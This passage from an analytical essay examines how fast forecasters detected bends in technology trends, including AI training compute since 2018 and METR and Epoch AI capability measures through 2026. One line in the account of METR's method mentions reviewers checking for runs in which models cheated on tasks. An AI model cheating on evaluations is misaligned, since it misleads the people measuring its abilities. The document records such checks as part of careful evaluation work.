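The start of an acceleration can be just as hard to date. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) examined six measures of storage, bandwidth and computing speed, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. They rejected a constant growth rate for all six and found that doubling times had become shorter over the period as a whole.

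Nagy and colleagues could not say what shape the acceleration took. One candidate was a curve whose doubling time shrinks steadily until it reaches zero on some future date. That is physically impossible, so growth would have to slow at some point, and the standard errors on the predicted dates were too large for the dates to mean anything. The other candidate was two straight lines on a logarithmic scale that meet at a bend. Both fitted the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The two-line model scored slightly better on five of the six measures, but Nagy and colleagues pointed out that anyone who allows one bend has no reason to rule out another. They also quoted a warning from the investor Steve Jurvetson that people can tell any story they like by choosing the segments.

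More than a century of data was thus enough to prove that growth had changed, but not that it had changed suddenly, let alone when. Telling a sudden change from a gradual one takes more evidence than detecting a change, and forecasts depend on which kind is assumed.

### How much of each lag was statistical

We can now compare the minimum times with how long official forecasts took to change. In the rows marked with an asterisk, the scatter is assumed, and doubling it would make the minimum time 1.6 times as long.

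| Bend | Minimum time | Actual lag of forecasts | Left to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speeds, 2004* | 1.4 years | 3 years | 1.6 years |
| Aircraft speed records, 1965* | 5 years | 34 years | 29 years |
| US productivity, 1973 | 4 to 9 years | 6 years | nothing |
| US productivity, 1995 | 4 to 9 years | 5 years | nothing |
| Intel's transistor density, 2012* | 4 years | 4 years | nothing |

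The clock-speed row assumes that growth fell from the roadmap's 17% a year to zero, with four new top speeds a year and scatter of 0.15 doublings. The actual evidence was stronger, because the figure for 2005 in the roadmap's 2005 edition was 0.45 doublings above Intel's fastest chip, a miss of three times the assumed scatter in a single comparison. Noise can account for about half of the three-year lag. The rest came from not checking the roadmap's model against products and from waiting two years for the next edition.

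The calculation assumes that Intel's doublings slowed from one every two years to one every two and a half, with scatter of 0.1 doublings and one data point per generation. Under those assumptions, the time needed to collect enough data explains the whole lag in recognizing the slowdown. Intel's engineers could see each delay coming, though, so the lack of data is a better excuse for outsiders than for Intel.

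Productivity forecasters did best in this comparison. They took five or six years to recognize the bends of 1973 and 1995, about as long as an ideal CUSUM test that raises one false alarm a century and is given both growth rates in advance. Their data were also worse than the formulas assume. In 1997, two years into the acceleration, the economist Alan Blinder put the trend at 1.1%, a sensible estimate from the figures then available and in line with the average of the previous 23 years. His estimate also fits the λ updating rule, which describes forecasters who learn about as fast as noisy data allow.

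The data did not clearly contradict even the Council of Economic Advisers' long optimism after 1983. Eighteen years after the 1973 bend, the standard error on average growth was still about 0.35 percentage points, so a projection of 2.1% was less than two standard errors from the actual 1.5%.

In aviation, almost none of the lag came from needing more data to detect the bend. The comparison is loose, because the forecasts that lasted until 1999 were about supersonic airliners, not speed records. Still, no plausible scatter in the data would have raised the detection time from five years to thirty-four.

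The International Energy Agency had even less excuse for its solar projections, which repeatedly showed growth stopping. Even if yearly shocks to installations had been as large as the growth, nine years of data would have ruled out zero growth at three standard errors. The agency kept making flat projections for more than twenty years. They were too low year after year, and Castle and colleagues treat such a run of errors in the same direction as the sign of a wrong trend. If high and low errors had been equally likely, the chance of ten low ones in a row would have been about one in a thousand.

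## AI training compute after 2018

A few extreme data points probably made the best-known trend in AI research look steeper than it was. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. In May 2018, OpenAI reported that the training compute of the largest models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. At that rate, the record set in October 2017 would have grown more than 500-fold by May 2020, but it only roughly doubled.

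### How OpenAI measured the trend

A neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, contains many adjustable numbers. Training means showing it examples and correcting those numbers. Each example takes a forward pass, in which the network computes an answer, and a backward pass, which works out the corrections and takes about twice as many operations. The total is

operations = 3 × operations per forward pass × number of examples × times each example appears

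AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, needed 1.5 billion operations per forward pass, and including the backward pass roughly tripled that. It was trained on 1.2 million images 90 times each, for a total of about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. When a publication lacked such details, OpenAI estimated the total by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and an assumed efficiency of one third. The two methods agree closely for AlexNet. Training compute is often measured in petaflop/s-days, each about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations.

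*AI and compute* (OpenAI, 2018) covered 15 models, chosen because they were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and had enough published information to estimate how much they used. Training compute grew 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind published in October 2017. OpenAI attributed the growth mainly to researchers using more chips at once and being willing to pay for them, and thought it could continue for several more years.

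The choice of models probably made the trend line too steep. An early one, a 2013 program for Atari games, used 200 times less compute than AlexNet, so it was not large for its time. A low point near the start and a very high one at the end both raise the slope.

In November 2019 OpenAI added older models to its analysis and found that training compute had doubled only about every two years from 1959 to 2012. The trend bent upward around 2012, and OpenAI published a measurement of the new rate about six years later. The 2019 update repeated the 3.4-month doubling time, although the record for training compute was by then two years old.

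### The record from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3

Training AlphaGo Zero took 1,860 petaflop/s-days of compute, according to *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018). Training GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020, took 3,640, according to *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022). That is one doubling in 31 months, when the old rate implied nine doublings.

The current database of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, lists GPT-3 at 3.1 × 10²³ operations, which matches the older figure, but AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰, about 250 times less than Carey's figure. On these numbers, compute grew 480-fold between the two models, close to the old rate. The AlphaGo Zero estimate changed fairly recently. *Tracking large-scale AI models*, a 2024 Epoch AI report by Rahman, Owen and You, still put it above 10²³.

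The new figure seems to leave out the games AlphaGo Zero played against itself to learn, which took nearly all of its compute. DeepMind's paper reports that the network trained on 3.1 million batches of 2,048 board positions. At roughly 10¹¹ operations per position, that training alone comes to about 6.5 × 10²⁰ operations, the same as the new figure, which leaves nothing for the games. Cost estimates also support the older number. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $12 million for AlphaStar, DeepMind's later StarCraft II program. Epoch AI's table lists AlphaStar as using 170 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which is hard to reconcile with a third of the cost.

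Growth slowed even if we accept the lower figure, but the slowdown started a year earlier. In that case, the record in 2017 was 6.6 × 10²¹, set by a Google translation system in September 2016. The record rose only about threefold over the next three years, then 14-fold in the eight months before GPT-3.

### How observers caught up

Carey's post appeared two months after OpenAI's. He calculated that if compute grew tenfold a year while its price fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years, the cost of the largest run would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that rate, the cost would rise from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero to $20 billion, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, within 3.5 to 4.5 years. A government willing to spend 1% of US output could sustain the trend for five or six years.

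Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, told a congressional committee in 2018 that the company expected the trend to continue for five more years, which would have meant growth of about 200,000-fold. GPT-4, the largest known model in mid-2023, used about 130 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and the older figure for AlphaGo Zero.

In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, a post revised in February 2019, Garfinkel argued that people who had just learned how fast compute was growing should conclude that its growth was less sustainable than they had thought, and that they had overestimated how much progress each increase in compute produced. For these reasons, he expected AI progress to slow fairly soon.

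Carey and Garfinkel were arguing about the future, and neither noticed that the record for training compute had already stopped rising. Alex Lyzhov pointed this out in a 2021 forum post. According to Sevilla and colleagues, he added seven newer models to OpenAI's data and found that GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. He put the doubling time since 2018 at more than two years.

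In January 2022, Lohn and Musser, researchers at Georgetown University, worked out what the old rate would have cost. They assumed a price of about $450 per petaflop/s-day, which Google charged for its AI chips at the time:

| Date | Cost of the largest run at the old rate |
|---|---|
| End of 2021 | Over $450 million |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion, as much as the US National Ignition Facility |
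| May 2023 | $13 billion, as much as the search for the Higgs boson |
| June 2026 | More than the yearly output of the United States |

If the price of compute halved every four years, the last date would move back by only five months.

Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two or three years and might already have done so, although they wrote that it had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3. They were right that the old rate could not last. They also expected future progress to rely far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute, and they advised policymakers to invest in talent rather than simply outspend rivals on computing power. But by Epoch AI's figures, the compute used in the largest known training run grew 1,600-fold in the five years after GPT-3.

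### Whether the trend bent

A month later, Sevilla and colleagues published estimates based on 123 models, finding that training compute had doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and about every six months since. They also repeated OpenAI's analysis over nearly the same period, September 2012 to December 2017, with 31 models instead of 15. This gave a doubling time of 3.7 months, so OpenAI's result was not an accident of its smaller sample. But the 95% range on the new estimate was 2.8 to 6.2 months, so a doubling time of six months was also consistent with the data up to 2017.

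The researchers favor the explanation that there were two trends, which OpenAI had fitted with a single line. Training compute for most models kept doubling every five or six months, but in late 2015 a few companies began to spend far more on flagship projects such as AlphaGo. Among the flagships, the doubling time rose from 3.0 months before the end of 2017 to 8.7 months afterwards, and the 95% ranges do not overlap. That suggests a bend, but the comparison starts from seven models, and the researchers first picked out the flagships by eye. They say they are not confident in the distinction. When they looked only at record-setting models and left out AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master, the doubling time was 7.2 months before 2016 and 7.5 months after.

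Later models allow another check. A straight line on a logarithmic scale from AlexNet to Grok 4, which the company xAI released in 2025, has a doubling time of 5.1 months. The table compares other large models with that line, using the older figure for AlphaGo Zero and Epoch AI's figures for the rest:

| Model | Date | Operations | Position relative to the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | on it by construction |
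| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 1.6 × 10²³ | 90 times above |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 2.6 times above |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | on it |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 times above |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | on it by construction |

AlphaGo Zero looks like a fluctuation here, a project that used so much compute that the rest of the field needed years to match it. If so, the 3.4-month doubling time was never a lasting trend, and most of the apparent bend came from measuring growth from an extreme point. This comparison relies on hindsight, though, and AlphaGo Zero was not the only early outlier, since Google's 2016 system was also about 20 times above the trend line. Compute for the largest training runs probably grew faster than usual until 2016 or 2017 and slower than usual for the next two or three years.

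People in 2018 could have seen part of this. Lohn and Musser calculated that OpenAI's trend line had reached 20,000 petaflop/s-days when GPT-3 came out. Following the line back to October 2017 gives about 35, so AlphaGo Zero was some 50 times above the trend it was supposed to illustrate. GPT-3 fell short of the line by a factor of five or six, and of a projection from AlphaGo Zero at the same growth rate by a factor of nearly 300.

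### Growth since 2020

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold a year. In 2024 Rahman and colleagues had used fourfold as the current rate. The cost of training has risen about 3.5-fold a year. Dividing five by 3.5 implies that compute per dollar has grown about 1.4-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's estimate that AI chips have improved 49% a year per dollar since 2023.

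The latest part of this record is the least reliable. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run. If growth continued at fivefold a year, the largest run of November 2026 would use about eight times as much compute. Companies may have trained models that large without publishing the details, or growth may have slowed, and outsiders can't easily tell which. Epoch AI labels its estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30. At fivefold a year, a 30-fold error equals about two years of growth, nearly as long as the pause between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3.

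There is also reason to expect slower growth soon. Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs account for about a third of the increase in compute since 2018. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense because the model would be out of date when finished, and on current trends companies will reach that limit around 2027. If the other sources of growth continued unchanged, fivefold annual growth would fall to roughly threefold, with a doubling time of about eight months. Companies could avoid this slowdown by adding chips faster.

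### The three dates and the cost of a run

| Kind of recognition | Date | Lag from October 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | July 2018, Carey on cost | 9 months |
| First costly decision | None found | |
| Forecast revision | February 2022, Sevilla and colleagues | 4 years |

The lags assume that the trend bent when AlphaGo Zero appeared. Carey gave the right reason for the slowdown but thought the trend could last at least 3.5 more years. If a warning must say that growth was already slowing, Lyzhov's was the first, more than three years after the bend. No company seems to have announced that it was cancelling a larger run because of the cost. Companies didn't pay for one, much as governments stopped paying for faster aircraft.

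Noise explains less than half of the four years. If two very large runs appeared each year and scattered around the trend by a factor of four, the formula for independent scatter gives a detection time of just under two years. A careful observer could then have detected the slowdown in the second half of 2019.

The cost of training runs was an early sign that the trend had bent. To stay on the old trend, the largest run had to cost five to eight times more every year. The estimates that Sevilla and colleagues cite instead fell from $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017 to $12 million for AlphaStar in 2019 and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020. These estimates are rough and rest on different assumptions about prices, but no plausible correction would produce the rise that the trend required. The first two estimates were available by early 2020, about a year before Lyzhov's post.

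## AI capability measures since 2024

AI capability is harder to measure than training compute, because a test that challenges one generation of models is often too easy for the next. The two most widely used measures are the time horizon, published by the nonprofit evaluator METR, and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI). Both began rising faster in 2024, the same year newspapers reported that AI progress was slowing. METR and Epoch AI did not confirm the acceleration until early 2026.

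### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives models tasks that people have also attempted, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR averages their successful times to get the task's length. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate.
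2. The model, equipped with software tools, attempts every task six times. A program scores the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon describes how hard a task the model can do, not how long the model works on it. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, METR's horizons were 137 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted on the forum LessWrong. These figures imply a β of about 0.8. The curve then gives GPT-5 an 89% chance on a ten-minute task and a 26% chance on an eight-hour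 one.

A 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, and a model's chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so someone who already knows it may finish a two-hour task much faster.

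METR plots the horizon of each record-setting model on a logarithmic scale against its release date, and the slope of the line gives the doubling time.

### How Epoch AI combines benchmarks

Benchmarks differ in difficulty, and few models have taken all of them, so their scores can't simply be averaged. Epoch AI uses item response theory, a method that exam designers developed to compare students who sat different papers. The formula is

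p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the test and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model with ability 1 scores 73% on a test of difficulty 0 and 27% on a test of difficulty 2. Models that have taken both tests show how much harder the second one is, and this allows a model that took only one of them to go on the same scale. Epoch AI then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

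METR's curve uses the same formula, with the logarithm of the time a task takes people in place of difficulty. METR therefore assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for models, while Epoch AI estimates difficulty from the models' own results. Epoch AI's method can combine many more kinds of test, but its points have no meaning outside the scale. A steady trend on the ECI is a constant number of points a year, not a constant doubling time.

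### The slowdown reports of late 2024

In November 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Within days Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. The reports concerned pretraining, in which a model learns by predicting huge amounts of text, and described companies turning to other methods.

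OpenAI had already released a model built with those methods, o1-preview, in September 2024. It was the first prominent reasoning model, trained to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. Companies train such models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem and an automatic check rewards the successful ones.

Time-horizon charts did not exist in 2024, but METR's later figures suggest that the reports described something real. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, its November 2023 version had 3.6, and GPT-4o had 5 or 6 in May 2024, less than one doubling in fourteen months. Nine months later, in February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour, at least ten times GPT-4o's horizon.

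It was probably right to read the reports as news about pretraining, but some readers wrongly concluded that AI progress as a whole was slowing.

### A possible speed-up in 2025

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., March 2025) introduced the time horizon, a measure of how long a task AI can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues tested models going back to GPT-2 (2019) on 170 tasks and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months. They wrote that, at that rate, AI systems would be able within five years to do many software tasks that take people a month. They noted that growth since 2024 might have been faster, but that estimate rested on about six models. The first reasoning model was then six months old, and detecting a change of this size takes about a year at best.

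GPT-5 then seemed to show that growth had not sped up. Between April and August 2025, the longest 50% horizon rose from 94 minutes, for OpenAI's o3, to 137, a doubling time of just under seven months, which matched the old rate. Commenters on LessWrong took GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a scenario published that April by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its chart showed growth speeding up and the 80% horizon reaching four hours by the end of the year. The commenters were right that the chart was too high for 2025, since the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year was about five hours and 80% horizons are several times shorter.

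The comparison between o3 and GPT-5 changed when METR measured both again on revised tasks. The new time horizons were 121 minutes for o3 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, which implies a doubling time of four and a half months. As with productivity in 1997, the data available at the time understated an acceleration.

### The revised tasks of January 2026

METR (2026) published the revision, version 1.1, on 29 January. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of these. The doubling times were:

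| Models included | Old tasks | Version 1.1 | Growth a year, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The first row hardly changed, partly because METR kept its old estimates for models from before 2023. In the second row, much of the change came from revised estimates for older models. METR's estimate for the original GPT-4 fell by 35%, while its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, rose by 11%. The lower starting point accounts for about four fifths of the increase in slope between those two models. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so neither rate is simply the correct one.

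The acceleration also appears on the old tasks, where models released since 2024 had a doubling time of 109 days. Its size is less certain than its existence, because the doubling time since 2024 is still estimated from few models.

Two later corrections mattered less. In March, METR fixed a curve-fitting mistake, and METR (2026) reported that other reasonable fits would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. When the horizon doubles every 89 days, a 35% reduction equals less than two months of progress.

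### A forecast that lasted five weeks

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress and now works at METR, published predictions for 2026 on 14 January. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra predicted 24 hours in case the recent rate was faster, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours.

On 20 February METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon it now puts at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026), a March post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December. The new evidence was a single measurement with a 95% range of 5 to 66 hours. Cotra relied more on Opus 4.6's results on long tasks. The model had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks estimated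 to take people more than eight hours.

Cotra's first forecast was too low because she gave little weight to the recent rate, although she knew it might be faster. Economists had done much the same in the 1990s. One more model led her to reverse that judgement.

### An S-curve with its midpoint in the past

Eleven days before METR published the figure for Opus 4.6, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data supported a slowdown just as well as exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models, and its midpoint fell on 6 June 2025, which would mean the fastest gains were already over.

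Ge and colleagues' result depends heavily on how they measured the misfit. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so an error by a factor of two counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimized squared errors in the horizon itself. Missing GPT-5's 137 minutes by 10% then adds about 190 to the total squared error, while overestimating GPT-4's old figure of 5.4 minutes by a factor of two adds only 29. The last few models therefore determine the shape of the curve, and the earlier years of exponential growth have little effect on it.

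An S-curve's midpoint is at half its ceiling, so a midpoint in mid-2025, when leading models had horizons of about 100 minutes, put the ceiling near 200 minutes. METR had already published an estimate of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, but that model was not among the 15 analyzed. Even the low end of METR's range for Opus 4.6 was above 300 minutes. The explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* said the newest measurement seemed to invalidate a recent argument against exponential growth, probably this S-curve argument. METR objects to S-curves because tiny differences in early data can produce very different ceilings, which Wagenvoort's simulations also showed.

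Ge and colleagues also proposed a more interesting model, in which the horizon is the product of two technologies:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

In the forecast, base ability and reasoning each follow an S-curve, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning. The fitted midpoints were 21 November 2024 for base ability, within two weeks of the slowdown reports, and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential trend until July 2026 and then levelled off. Extrapolating from the last model in the data with a seven-month doubling time gives a horizon of about six hours for that July. By November, METR had measured horizons of about a work week, so the plateau did not occur when forecast.

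Ge and colleagues' broader argument is still a good one. When the effects of several technologies multiply, their growth rates add. Each technology contributes its full rate early and almost nothing once it matures, so growth slows unless new technologies keep arriving. Ge and colleagues read METR's exponential as a bet that breakthroughs will continue. They also said that they were offering an alternative, not a rigorous forecast, and that their comparison used the same data for fitting and testing.

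### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

A curve with more adjustable numbers nearly always fits the past better, so a good fit is weak evidence for it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published on 16 April, compared curves by hindcasting instead. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, a mathematics index built from several benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The eight candidate curves were:

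| Curve | Formula for the score y at time t | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and others | A jump, a new pace or both |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two that meet at a break | At most one sudden bend |
| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
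| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Pace grows by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite score on a finite date |

Because METR's horizon enters as a logarithm, the exponential curve means that its doubling time keeps shrinking.

The test imitated a forecaster who updates with each new model:

1. Epoch AI fitted every curve to the earliest part of the data, up to January 2024 for METR's horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. These dates left at least four or five points for each curve.
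2. It measured how far each curve missed the next point, and all later points within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It had chosen six months as the main yardstick in advance.
3. It added one observation to the fitting data and repeated the process to the end of the record.
4. It ranked the curves by average error, then checked the ranking by leaving out single observations or blocks of a tenth of the data. Any curve that beat the winner in at least 5% of these checks counted as one of the best.

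Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways. One used only models that set a record on release, another used the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and two turned the records into daily series. The daily series matter because companies now release models more often, which can look like faster progress. The main conclusions were the same for all four.

Three of the four measures had accelerated relative to a single straight line from 2023. For all three, fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast, meaning the trend jumped and bent at about the same time. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the test did not establish how fast progress now is or whether it is still speeding up.

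The split was also easier to draw in 2026 than earlier. The first forecasts for METR's horizon and the ECI used data from before reasoning models existed, so nobody could have fitted a separate line for them then. Epoch AI adds that "reasoning" covers several changes that came within a few months of each other, including more reinforcement learning and more computing power spent on each answer.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its results best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the benchmark allows a model five submissions and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so its test could easily have missed a bend.

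The three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics. Companies have deliberately worked on both, and both suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. The WeirdML result shows that easy checking does not guarantee faster progress, since a program scores those answers too.

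### A temporary boost or faster growth still to come

Some forecasters think the acceleration will fade because reinforcement learning began with very little compute. Suppose a company uses 1 unit of compute on it for every 100 on the rest of training. A tenfold increase raises the total by 9%, a second raises it by another 82%, and a third makes it more than five times as large. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the total, the compute used for it can grow only as fast as total training compute.

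Two years of doubling every three and a half months would leave horizons about ten times longer than the seven-month rate would have. If growth then returned to the old rate, later observers would see a jump equal to about two years of progress at that rate. In early 2026, people who held this view expected the old rate to return in 2026 or 2027. It had not returned by November 2026, but their forecast runs through the end of 2027.

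The opposite view is that doubling times will keep shrinking because AI systems increasingly do AI research. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and the first takes 3.6 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 36 months. Growth would eventually have to slow, as with the similar curve that Nagy and colleagues fitted to older technologies, but the horizon could follow the curve long enough to matter a great deal. Published horizons have grown faster since 2024, but they don't clearly show that doubling times are still shrinking. The best evidence for this view comes from inside AI companies.

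### What happens when the tasks run out

METR needs failures as well as successes to fit its curve. When a model solves nearly every task, many horizons are consistent with its results, and the estimate depends on the few hardest tasks. The 95% range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of 12. At version 1.1's doubling time since 2024, that is more than ten months of progress.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, called the new set of tasks "nearly saturated" weeks after the set's release. The set contained no task longer than 30 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's list of models without a published time horizon came to include Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A bend in mid-2026 would have been very hard to see on the chart.

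Forecasters had the same trouble with another time horizon, the one for problems a model must answer without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, a group of researchers predicted that this horizon would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Within months, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put OpenAI's new model at roughly 15 to 40 minutes. This model was also near the upper limit of what the group's tasks could measure, so the plausible range was 8 minutes to an hour.

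Harder tasks would solve only part of the problem. Cotra points out that one person must do a one-hour debugging job alone, but a team can divide a month-long project. If most long projects consist of shorter ones, a model that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of almost any length by working alongside other models. Its horizon, measured by the time one person would need, could then rise sharply without a matching gain in ability. A METR colleague has suggested using the time a large team would need instead.

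The scale is also uneven for short tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models moved through the easier range mostly in 2024, so the scale probably exaggerated their progress that year. This unevenness can't explain the fast growth since then, when horizons were already above 30 minutes.

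### The figures of autumn 2026

METR released a new set of tasks on 20 November, many of them far longer than before. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can do tasks that take people about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025 would grow to about 54 hours in a year, so the new figures are in line with the faster trend. Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours was too low. The March guess of more than 100 hours may be too high, since a 40-hour horizon would take almost five months to reach 100 hours at this rate.

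The new doubling time is close to the 109 days that METR found for models since 2024 on its original tasks, so time horizons give no clear sign that growth has sped up again. The original chart showed a doubling time of seven months, but some press accounts reported it as four because the faster rate had become more familiar.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on unusual access to the company, estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate is measured on Epoch AI's index, the ECI, and is summarized in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Progress had already sped up in 2024, so this would be a second bend in the trend. The evaluators thought that AI doing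 research probably caused most of the new acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, and they wrote that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Forecasters responded within days. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires AI to drive progress at twice the fastest earlier rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, reported on 10 November that the AI Futures Project had moved its forecasts to much earlier dates. In August, even the forecaster who expected the fastest progress had given a 50% chance that AI would replace the best human AI researchers before 2029. By November, all the forecasters thought this was likely in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.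 They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The biggest reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which Lifland and colleagues took to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of that by November below 4%. They then tried several simple extrapolations, which mostly pointed to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but could not confidently explain why their model had been wrong. The extrapolations are not independent, since most continue recent trends in the same few measures.

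Davidson (2026) concluded in *Updates from METR report* that AI would automate AI research sooner than Davidson had thought, but that the case for an explosion of progress afterwards was only moderately stronger. A doubling of speed rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold researchers back, but the shortage could still slow them later.

### Checkable and open-ended work

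November's tasks also included work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, said the weakness on open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

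That month Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan had argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that there was a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. METR's results support the claim that the chasm exists, but they are weaker evidence that it is growing, because showing growth would require scores on the same open-ended tasks at several dates.

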